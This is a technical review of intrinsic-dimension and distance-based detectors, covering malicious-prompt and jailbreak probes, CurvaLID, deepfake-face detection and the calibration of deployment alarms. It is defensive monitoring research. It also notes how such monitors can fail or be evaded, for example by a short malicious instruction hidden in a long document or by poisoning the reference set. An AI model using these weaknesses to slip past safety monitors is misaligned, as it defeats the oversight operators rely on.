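Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, studied 2,244 documents from the Pile, a collection of web text, books, code and research papers. They kept the first 1,024 tokens of each so that length could not affect the estimates. They ran these prompts through Llama, Mistral, Pythia and OPT models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and applied Gride to the token embeddings, using each token's second and fourth nearest neighbours.

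They then cut prompts into blocks, with sizes ranging from 256 tokens down to one, and shuffled the blocks. In a sample prompt, smaller blocks gave a higher peak in the dimension profile, and across all 2,244 prompts, shuffling every token raised the average. Two other estimators, ESS and TLE, gave the same result. In a separate test on Wikipedia text, they kept the word order but replaced some words with random ones. The dimension was higher with 10% of the words replaced, and it stopped rising at around 40% to 60%.

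Shuffling probably raises the estimate by breaking up groups of similar tokens. A report on a trial might use "court" 20 times in much the same sense, and the model gives those tokens similar embeddings. After shuffling, each "court" has a different set of words before it, so the embeddings move apart.

Shuffled text is also hard to predict. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged surprisal over each prompt and found that unshuffled prompts with higher surprisal also had higher dimension. This held in all four models from the early layers onward. In OPT, the rank correlation reached 0.73.

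They trace the link to the model's last step, which computes a score, or logit, for each word in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. In their toy example, the predictions spread evenly over every possible way of dividing the probability among D words. The average entropy, or uncertainty, of a prediction is then

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D ≈ log D − 0.42,

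so it grows with the number of directions in which predictions can vary.

They suggest that this reflects a basic property of softmax, but that can't be the whole explanation, because doubling every logit makes every prediction more confident without changing the distance ratios, and so without changing the dimension. The correlation must also depend on which texts the model reads and how it scales its logits for them.

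Pedashenko and colleagues found almost no correlation between dimension and prediction error once they controlled for text length. Viswanathan's prompts all had 1,024 tokens, so length can't explain the difference between the two studies, but the choice of texts might. The Pile includes code and other unusual formats, whereas Pedashenko and colleagues removed about a third of their original texts because they had fewer than 150 tokens or had unstable or extreme dimensions. Extreme texts may account for much of the correlation in the Pile, since Pedashenko and colleagues still found a weak link among texts of very low dimension. The two groups also used different estimators.

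For spotting scrambled text, surprisal seems the better first choice in any case. The model's own predictions supply it directly, without a neighbour search.

### The opposite effect across prompts

Cheng and colleagues studied a cloud of last-token embeddings, one per passage, and found that shuffling lowered its dimension. To compare this kind of cloud directly with the cloud of a single prompt's tokens, Viswanathan and colleagues cut a 20-token passage from each of their 2,244 prompts and built a cloud from the last tokens. Shuffling lowered the peak dimension of this cloud too, even though it raised the dimension within individual prompts from the same documents.

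Both results make sense if the last token's embedding summarises the passage before it. Real passages differ in topic, grammar and tone, and a trained model picks up these differences, so the summaries vary in many directions. Scrambled passages contain little to summarise beyond the words themselves, so their summaries can differ in fewer ways. Within a single coherent passage, by contrast, the tokens share a topic and much of their context, and shuffling removes what they have in common.

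Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a lack of shared meaning raises the dimension within a prompt and lowers it across prompts, but they don't explain why the effect should reverse.

The relation with surprisal also reverses. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, Cheng and colleagues found that a higher peak in dimension went with lower surprisal, though the correlation was only −0.46 and could be due to chance (p = 0.09). A detector for scrambled text would have to flag a fall in dimension if it used one embedding per prompt, but a rise if it used all the tokens of one prompt. A reported rise in dimension therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which of these two sets of points was measured.

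### A probe for malicious prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues also used the dimension profile to detect malicious prompts before the model answers. Many of these were jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. The researchers computed the profile in Llama and trained a logistic regression, or probe, on it to separate malicious from benign prompts in three datasets named MALICIOUS, JAILBREAK and ATTACK. They kept only prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, with 3,000 of each kind.

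For comparison, they trained a second probe on entropy. A tool called the Tuned Lens turns each layer's embeddings into next-token predictions, and the probe uses the average entropy of those predictions at every layer. The table gives the accuracy of both probes and the results of a further test on shorter prompts.

| Dataset | Dimension, 500–1,000 tokens | Entropy, 500–1,000 tokens | Dimension, 100–200 tokens | Entropy, 100–200 tokens |
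|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS | 94% | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| JAILBREAK | 92% | 65% | 60% | 94% |
| ATTACK | 90% | 98% | 89% | 96% |

Two widely used safety classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, scored between 52% and 80% on the long prompts. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained on other prompts from the same datasets.

On short prompts, the entropy probe performs best in every comparison. Viswanathan and colleagues say the dimension estimates need about 500 tokens to be reliable, and most questions people type into a chatbot are far shorter.

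The JAILBREAK results are hard to believe as they stand. In every length band up to 500 tokens, the dimension probe scored between 59% and 68% and the entropy probe between 88% and 98%. Above 500 tokens, the dimension probe scored 92% and the entropy probe 65%. Longer prompts should help the dimension probe, but there is no obvious reason for the entropy probe's score to drop so sharply.

ATTACK shows a similar reversal. Between the 400–500 band and the 500–600 band, the dimension probe rises from 88% to 97% while the entropy probe falls from 97% to 88%. Swapped labels could explain both reversals, as could small or unbalanced samples, which can't be ruled out because the paper doesn't give the number of prompts in each band. Until someone repeats the test, the dimension probe's large lead on JAILBREAK is weak evidence that that probe can outperform the entropy probe.

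Another problem is that the benign prompts and the attacks came from different sources. The original ATTACK dataset contained only attacks, so Viswanathan and colleagues added benign texts from the Pile. A probe could therefore score well by distinguishing web documents from chatbot instructions. Within-input dimension would help it do this because dimension varies with genre. Prompt length is a less likely shortcut, since the dimension probe still reached 88% or 89% on ATTACK when all the prompts were within 100 tokens of one another in length.

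Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much such shortcuts can matter by training classifiers on the full embeddings of four language models, using 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the dataset was enough to predict the label. The AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts than when Fomin held out a whole dataset for testing.

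Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found even larger drops. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but one trained on Llama embeddings recognised only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, an unfamiliar dataset. On the familiar data, a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes. The researchers also rewrote harmful requests to be harmless while keeping their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled most of these malicious.

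Neither study tested dimension profiles. A profile of about 32 numbers holds much less information than an embedding of 4,096 numbers, so it may offer fewer shortcuts, but it still reflects style and genre.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested transfer by training a probe on each dataset, using only layers up to the 15th, and testing it on the others. They describe the transfer as robust, particularly from MALICIOUS and ATTACK, and infer that malicious prompts from different sources share a geometric footprint. This is better evidence than a test within one dataset. But the probes could be detecting the long role-playing instructions typical of jailbreaks rather than malice. The datasets might also share some jailbreaks, and the researchers report no check for duplicates. A more informative test would pair each jailbreak with a harmless prompt of the same length and style.

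*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about averages over a whole prompt. At an intermediate layer of Llama, safe and jailbreak prompts had broadly similar average entropy, but entropy tended to rise or fall steadily from token to token in the jailbreaks and stayed flatter in the safe prompts. Within-input dimension would miss such a trend unless the trend also changed the distances between tokens, because its estimators ignore token order.

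### CurvaLID and the choice of embedding

Yung, Huang and colleagues (*CurvaLID*, 2025) tried within-prompt dimension and rejected it. They estimated LID at each token from the other tokens of the same prompt, using RoBERTa embeddings, and averaged the results. Most benign and adversarial datasets averaged around 10. Each token's nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the". After they removed these, the averages ran from 3.9 to 6.1 for the benign datasets and from 4.1 to 7.3 for the adversarial ones, so the ranges still overlapped too much to separate them.

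They also computed a single dimension for each prompt's whole cloud, and it mostly tracked prompt length, with a correlation of 0.92. This is expected, since small samples tend to give low estimates. Half of their benign prompts had fewer than 106 characters, or perhaps 25 tokens. Such short prompts may be why they got nothing useful from within-prompt dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues did find it useful, but they also had the advantage of a full profile across layers.

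CurvaLID, the detector that Yung and colleagues built instead, uses one embedding per prompt and doesn't take it from the language model that it protects. It works in four steps:

1. A small convolutional network learns to tell which of four benign datasets a prompt comes from.
2. The network's second-to-last layer turns each prompt into 128 numbers, and CurvaLID estimates the LID of that point from its distances to other prompts.
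3. CurvaLID also measures how sharply the direction of the embeddings changes from one word to the next, which Yung and colleagues call text curvature.
4. A second network, trained on both benign and adversarial prompts, combines the LID and the curvature into a verdict.

The method-of-moments estimate of local intrinsic dimension (LID) averaged 3.5 for benign prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones. On 2,519 prompts, LID alone gave 95.8% accuracy, and adding curvature raised this to 99.2%.

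Displacement is the most likely reason for the gap. The first network learns to arrange only four benign datasets, so other kinds of prompts tend to land away from them, where LID is high. Yung and colleagues did not test whether plain k-NN distance on the same 128 numbers would work as well.

If this explanation is right, harmless prompts from an unfamiliar source should also set off false alarms, and to some extent they do. When Yung and colleagues trained CurvaLID with only two of the benign datasets and tested it with the other two, it wrongly flagged 5.9% of benign prompts, up from 1.6%. The rate was 8% for TruthfulQA, one of the unfamiliar datasets. They emphasise that overall accuracy was still 98.2%, but it was that high partly because CurvaLID caught every attack in the test.

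One of the four adversarial datasets, MathAttack, consists of arithmetic word problems altered to make models get them wrong. CurvaLID flagged all of them, but the benign data had no dedicated set of ordinary word problems, so CurvaLID may have learned to flag arithmetic word problems in general.

Each prompt in GCG, another adversarial dataset, includes a string of near-gibberish that a computer search has tuned to make a model comply. Yung and colleagues had GPT-4o reorder the words of these attacks, and CurvaLID still flagged every GCG prompt. They acknowledge that reordering probably ruins many of the attacks. CurvaLID can't take this into account because it doesn't use the protected model's responses. But it can protect a model whose embeddings are secret, and it gives a prompt the same score whichever model the prompt is meant for.

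### The patches of a forged face

*GLID* (Yang and Liu, 2026) applies within-input dimension to fake pictures of faces. Yang and Liu first made a detector by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on FaceForensics++, a standard set of real and manipulated videos. Such detectors tend to miss forgeries from kinds of generator not in their training data.

GLID adds a signal from a second image model, DINOv3, which was not trained on forgeries. DINOv3 divides a face into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and produces 256 patch embeddings at each layer. GLID computes the Levina-Bickel estimate at every patch from its neighbours within the same picture, then averages over the patches. Yang and Liu computed these averages at four layers with three values of k, but the final score uses only a middle layer and the deepest of the four.

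GLID computes the dimension without a reference set, but before using it, GLID subtracts the average for the FaceForensics++ training frames and divides by their standard deviation. Those frames therefore act as a reference set for judging the value, although the GLID paper describes the signal as needing none.

The final score is

z + 0.1 · 4p(1 − p) · s,

where z is the detector's own standardised score, p is that score converted into a probability of forgery, and s is the dimension signal, which GLID also shrinks when it is close to average. The factor 4p(1 − p) is 1 when the detector is completely unsure and about 0.04 when it is 99% confident, so the dimension matters mainly in doubtful cases. Yang and Liu chose the weight of 0.1 using only training data.

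The table gives AUC on 16 test sets, which Yang and Liu group by type of forgery. In re-enacted videos, a real person's face moves to match someone else's expressions or speech. DFDC and WildDeepfake contain mixed or unknown types of forgery.

| Test images | Dimension alone | Fine-tuned detector | GLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generated faces | 0.791 | 0.731 | 0.816 |
| Swapped faces | 0.551 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
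| Re-enacted faces | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.720 |
| DFDC | 0.525 | 0.647 | 0.636 |
| WildDeepfake | 0.513 | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| All 16 sets | 0.548 | 0.798 | 0.805 |

The gain is tiny overall but substantial on generated faces. Dimension alone also beats the fine-tuned detector on those images, though it is nearly useless on everything else.

The best layer depends on the generator. For faces from StyleGAN, an older type of generator, dimension alone reached 0.863 at the deepest layer. For faces from diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise, it reached 0.892 halfway through the network but only 0.581 at the deepest layer. The pattern was similar with three other image models and two other estimators. A monitor that uses only one layer could fail to detect faces from an entire family of generators.

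The evidence on generated faces comes from just two test sets, one for each family. In the diffusion set, the real faces come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the fakes come from elsewhere. As with the malicious prompts, some of the signal may reflect differences between the collections rather than forgery. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the AUC only from 0.822 to 0.783, so differences in compression probably don't explain all of the signal.

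A small amount of extra training data made the dimension signal unnecessary. Yang and Liu added 113 generated faces, about 1% of the training set, and retrained the detector. Its AUC on generated faces without the dimension signal rose from 0.720 to 0.873, and the gain from adding the signal fell from +0.100 to −0.003.

This experiment appears to have given the dimension signal a much larger weight than 0.1. At every amount of added data, the signal lowered the AUC on re-enacted faces by 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.005 in the main results. Yang and Liu found losses of that size elsewhere with a weight of 1. A smaller weight might leave some benefit, but little is left to gain once the detector has a few examples. The dimension signal is therefore most useful when a new generator has appeared and nobody has yet collected samples from it.

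GLID also flags some genuine faces as forgeries, especially those with sunglasses or heavy makeup. It often misses forgeries that change only the mouth to match new speech, because a few altered patches barely change an average over 256 patches. For the same reason, a within-prompt alarm could miss a malicious instruction hidden in a long, ordinary document. Twenty tokens in a 1,000-token document are only 2% of the cloud, while the smallest change Viswanathan and colleagues tested was 10%.

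## Setting an alarm threshold in deployment

To turn an intrinsic-dimension score into an alarm, the designer chooses a threshold at which the system should stop or call a person. The threshold is usually a high percentile of the scores of normal inputs. Those scores depend on the detector's exact configuration, so the designer has to fix the configuration before choosing the threshold.

### Configuration and calibration

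The configuration of a LID alarm consists of the model version, the layer, any normalisation, the reference set, k and the estimator. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) illustrates how much such choices matter for a plain distance score. With embeddings from CodeBERT, a language model for program code, the mean AUC at the input layer was 0.500, which is no better than guessing. The best combination was layer 3 with k = 1 after whitening (rescaling the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance), which reached 0.739. The best result without whitening was 0.710.

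The score of 0.739 is the highest in a large grid of settings, so new kinds of unfamiliar code would probably give a lower one. A designer can avoid this bias by using separate groups of normal inputs to build the reference set, choose the configuration, set the threshold and run a final check.

Changing any part of the configuration after setting the threshold makes the threshold wrong. Suppose all normal inputs have a local dimension of 20, and the Levina-Bickel estimator with k = 20 neighbors flags 5% of them at a threshold of 28.9. If someone halves k to speed up the search and keeps the threshold, the estimates vary more and the false-alarm rate rises to about 11%. Fine-tuning or replacing the model also changes the scores.

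With 1,000 held-out normal inputs, the obvious threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about the 50th-highest score. This gives the right rate on average, but any one held-out set may be unrepresentative. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to choose a higher threshold that keeps the rate below the target with a stated probability. A designer who wants to be 90% sure that the rate is no higher than 5% would use about the 41st-highest of 1,000 scores, or the second-highest of 100.

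This method is a form of conformal prediction, which calibrates a decision by ranking a new score among held-out ones. The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the held-out data, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) notes about a similar threshold for robots. The threshold limits false alarms on familiar data but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the alarm will catch.

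### How much noise hides

Estimation noise limits detection even with a perfectly calibrated threshold. Suppose normal inputs have a true local dimension of 20 and abnormal ones 25. With k = 20, the standard deviations of the estimates are about 4.9 and 6.1. If the estimates were normally distributed, the AUC would be

Φ(5 / √(4.9² + 6.1²)) ≈ 0.74,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The exact distribution is skewed and gives about 0.75. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector would catch only 22% of the abnormal inputs. Catching 95% of them would mean flagging about 72% of the normal ones.

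Using 100 neighbours would raise the AUC to about 0.94. In 20 dimensions, the 100th neighbour is about 8% farther away than the 20th if the density is constant, so a larger k is worth trying. Using 100 won't help if the reference set has only 60 examples of the relevant kind, because the other 40 neighbours would be examples of other kinds.

These figures assume that every normal input has the same dimension. Real inputs vary, which increases the overlap. However, an embedding far from the reference data can have a LID well above 25, which would make it easier to detect.

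### Rare events

Most alarms will be false if abnormal inputs are rare. If 1 in 1,000 of a million inputs is abnormal, a detector that catches 95% of abnormal inputs and flags 5% of normal ones will raise 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms will be correct. At one minute per alarm, reviewers would need roughly 850 hours to find those 950 inputs.

Distance scores on large image benchmarks often do much worse than this. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar images also flagged 34% of normal images with k-NN distance and 27% with Mahalanobis distance. These figures are averages over six test sets for one vision transformer. If 1 input in 1,000 were unfamiliar, about 1 in 360 alarms would be correct with k-NN distance and 1 in 290 with Mahalanobis distance.

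If the detector catches 95% of out-of-distribution inputs, its false-alarm rate would have to be just under 0.1% for half its alarms to be correct. Such a low rate is also hard to verify, because the designer needs at least 2,302 held-out normal inputs to be 90% sure that the rate is below 0.1%, even with the threshold set at the highest of their scores. A high false-alarm rate may still be acceptable if responding to an alarm takes little effort, such as asking the user for a second photograph.

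### Watching a window of inputs

An operator can also compute one estimate from a window of recent inputs, which averages out much of the noise. With 1,000 inputs of dimension 20, the standard error of TwoNN is about 0.63. If the dimension of every input rose to 22, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the change about 92% of the time.

A window is much less sensitive to a change in a few inputs. If 5% of them behave as dimension 40 and the rest stay at 20, the maximum-likelihood form of TwoNN gives

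1 / (0.95/20 + 0.05/40) ≈ 20.5.

The same alarm would detect this only about one time in five. Reaching 95% detection would require a window of about 17,000 inputs. The calculation assumes that each input's distance ratio is an independent draw from the Pareto law for its own dimension. In a real point cloud, abnormal inputs also change the distances around their neighbours, and nearby points share neighbours, so the actual shift could be larger or smaller than calculated.

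Counting individual alarms would work better in this example. If we score each input against the reference set with k = 20 and a threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs, a normal window produces about 50 alarms, give or take 7. The count rises to about 93 if 5% of the inputs behave as if they had dimension 40.

TwoNN is more sensitive to repetition. Suppose 5% of inputs come from a script that sends many slight variations of the same query. If those inputs behave as dimension 5, the window estimate falls to 17.4, more than four standard errors below normal. A window alarm therefore works best for detecting bursts of near-copies and changes that affect most inputs, such as a fogged lens or a new preprocessing step.

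The operator can calibrate a window alarm on past windows of the same size. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses this approach for models that make predictions from tables of data. If a new window comes from the same distribution as K calibration windows, its estimate is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1. For a target rate α, the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1). With 19 calibration windows, an alarm that sounds only when the new estimate is the highest has a 5% false-alarm rate. At one window an hour, that averages more than one false alarm a day. The guarantee fails on weekends if weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic and the calibration windows cover only weekdays.

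### Access and computing cost

All of these alarms need embeddings, which companies that offer a model over the internet often don't return. The operator can compute them with a separate encoder, as CurvaLID does for prompts, but the protected model may represent the input quite differently.

When embeddings are available, one neighbour search per prompt adds little computation. Comparing an embedding of 4,096 numbers with 50,000 stored ones takes about 205 million multiplications, while a language model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion for every token it processes. The stored embeddings take up about 820 megabytes at 32-bit precision. But searching at all 32 layers for every token would add about 80% to the model's own computation and require 26 gigabytes of stored embeddings.

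Approximate search is faster but sometimes misses a true neighbour, which changes the distance ratios. The designer should therefore set the threshold with the same search software that the deployed alarm will use.

The Mahalanobis distance needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, so the time to score an input doesn't grow with the reference set. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) used it in *SentryVLA* to monitor a robot's control model. Computing the score took 0.319 milliseconds, while the model took 231 milliseconds to propose ten candidate movements.

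### When the reference set goes stale

Normal inputs change over time, and a fixed threshold then produces more false alarms than intended. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured this in 96 settings with image, text and document models. A threshold set on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate gave 19.4% on later normal data. Shifting the old reference data to the new average didn't help, because the embeddings' spread had changed along many directions.

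Letting the detector update itself can be worse. Some detectors add the inputs that look most abnormal to a stored collection of abnormal examples. When real abnormal inputs are few and arrive in bursts, the detector adds unusual normal inputs instead. Similar normal inputs then look more abnormal, so the detector adds those too. In Balachandran's tests, normal inputs came to make up more than 90% of the collection, and AUC fell by 0.163 on average.

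Detectors that added normal-looking inputs to the reference set lost only 0.026. LID could be more vulnerable to mistaken additions than the scores in those tests, because a single nearby reference can lower it sharply. An attacker who got one harmful input into the reference set might hide many similar ones.

Balachandran prevents the runaway updating by judging each candidate against a set that the detector never changes. A second method resets the threshold using recent unlabelled inputs. It kept the average false-alarm rate at 4.2%, below the 10% target, but caught only about two-thirds as many abnormal inputs as a threshold set using the correct labels.

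Some of this loss is unavoidable. If abnormal inputs look exactly like the most unusual normal ones, nobody can tell from unlabelled data whether they are abnormal or whether the normal data has drifted. A method that keeps false alarms at or below a rate α under drift can then catch at most

α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the abnormal inputs, where π is their share of the stream. With α = 0.10 and π = 0.05, the limit is 69%. People therefore have to label some recent inputs, and they should include a random sample of inputs that raised no alarm. Checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not misses.

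### Experience with robots

There seems to be no published field trial of an intrinsic-dimension alarm on a multimodal system. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The monitors in these tests use the model's internal embeddings or activations, but none estimates dimension. They are also designed to predict whether the robot will fail rather than to detect unfamiliar surroundings.

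Lyu and colleagues got their most encouraging results on a physical robot. Across 240 runs of six tasks, the Mahalanobis distance separated failed from successful runs with an AUC of 0.912. In another test, they placed an object out of reach so that the arm would move towards its limits. The robot's built-in protection stopped it in all 20 trials without the monitor, whereas the robot paused early in 16 of 20 trials with it. They don't report how often the monitor would have paused the robot if the object had been within reach.

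In one simulated test, their threshold flagged 156 of 259 failed runs and only 3 of 341 successful ones, so 98% of its alarms were correct. But 43% of the runs in that test failed. If only 1 run in 1,000 failed, about 6% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

They also compared the Mahalanobis distance with a k-NN score on the same layer in LIBERO-10, a set of longer simulated tasks. On tasks not used to fit the detectors, the AUC was 0.641 for Mahalanobis and 0.552 for k-NN. Another table in the paper swaps the Mahalanobis results for familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but Mahalanobis has the higher AUC either way.

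In another simulated test, novelty scores did especially poorly on unfamiliar tasks. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear model to estimate from the activations how much of a task remains. Their monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls behind schedule. They compared it with several others, including the detector from *SAFE* (2025), which learns from failed and successful runs. The table gives AUC for whole runs.

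| Monitor | All tasks in training | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the camera image | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| Density of successful activations | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| SAFE, trained on failures | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Progress estimate | 0.909 | 0.900 |

In an unfamiliar task, successful and failed runs both look new, so novelty does little to predict which runs will fail. LID measured against a reference set would probably have the same problem.

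The results on a physical robot are less clear. For judging individual moments in a run, Bhardwaj and colleagues report an overall AUC of 0.78 for the progress estimate and 0.69 for the density score. But the density score is higher in the unweighted averages of their six per-task figures, at 0.76 against 0.72 for the progress estimate.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) report that their monitor had an AUC of 0.991 on four simulated tasks but only 0.70 and 0.60 on two physical ones. The best version fixed in advance reached 0.84 and 0.70. They attribute the drop to short recordings, because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

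A monitor with a high AUC can also give frequent warnings during normal operation. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026), a monitor reached an AUC of 0.972 for spotting the moments before a failure when a black rectangle covered part of the image. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with clear images, it averaged 3.32 separate warnings per run on clear images. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot completed only 57 of 100 such runs. Still, a 5% false-alarm rate at every step adds up over hundreds of steps. The designer should calibrate on the highest score in each normal run, so that the rate applies to whole runs.

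### A test that could justify an intrinsic-dimension alarm

In a convincing test, the researchers would first fix the configuration and state how much better than the alternatives the dimension score must be. They could use some example shifts to choose the layer and k, but they would need different shifts for the final test. For example, Mahato and Ren fitted their monitor on covered images, and its AUC fell from 0.972 to 0.689 when they shifted the camera image instead. The test should also include both subtle and obvious shifts, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best score can differ between them.

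The researchers would compute k-NN and Mahalanobis distances on the same layers, with the same normalisation and reference inputs. They would combine every score in the same way, either across layers or with an existing detector. For alarms on a window of inputs or on the tokens of one prompt, spectral entropy is the natural alternative to compare with intrinsic dimension.

Each detector would then get its own threshold at the same false-alarm rate, perhaps 5%, 1% and 0.1%, with a separate group of normal inputs to check the actual rate. AUC alone isn't enough to compare detectors. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulated test, two versions of the SAFE detector had AUCs of 0.930 and 0.923. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the first caught 77% of failures by the end of a run and the second caught 72%. But halfway through, the first had caught 8% and the second 37%, which matters if someone has to intervene.

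Comparing detectors also requires enough independent examples. If two detectors catch 80% and 85% of abnormal inputs in separate samples, each sample must contain about 440 abnormal inputs before a 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Testing both detectors on the same inputs usually requires fewer. Frames from one video or messages from one user are not independent, so researchers should resample whole videos or users when they calculate uncertainty.

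A detector meant for security should be tested against attackers who know the layer, k, the threshold and how the detector chooses its reference inputs. Some attackers should also have the exact reference set, because a deployed system could leak it. The attackers that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues simulated did not have this set. Each detector should be tested with the same number of attack attempts, and the main result should be the share of altered inputs that fool the model and do not trigger the alarm.

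If the dimension score still outperforms the alternatives, the operator can first run it on live traffic without letting it block anything. Reviewers would check every alarm, or a random sample if there are too many, along with a random sample of the unflagged inputs. This trial would measure false alarms well but misses only roughly, because if 1 input in 1,000 is abnormal, a sample of 3,000 unflagged inputs would contain at most about three misses on average. Planting abnormal inputs could give a better estimate of the misses, but only for the kinds the operator thought to plant.
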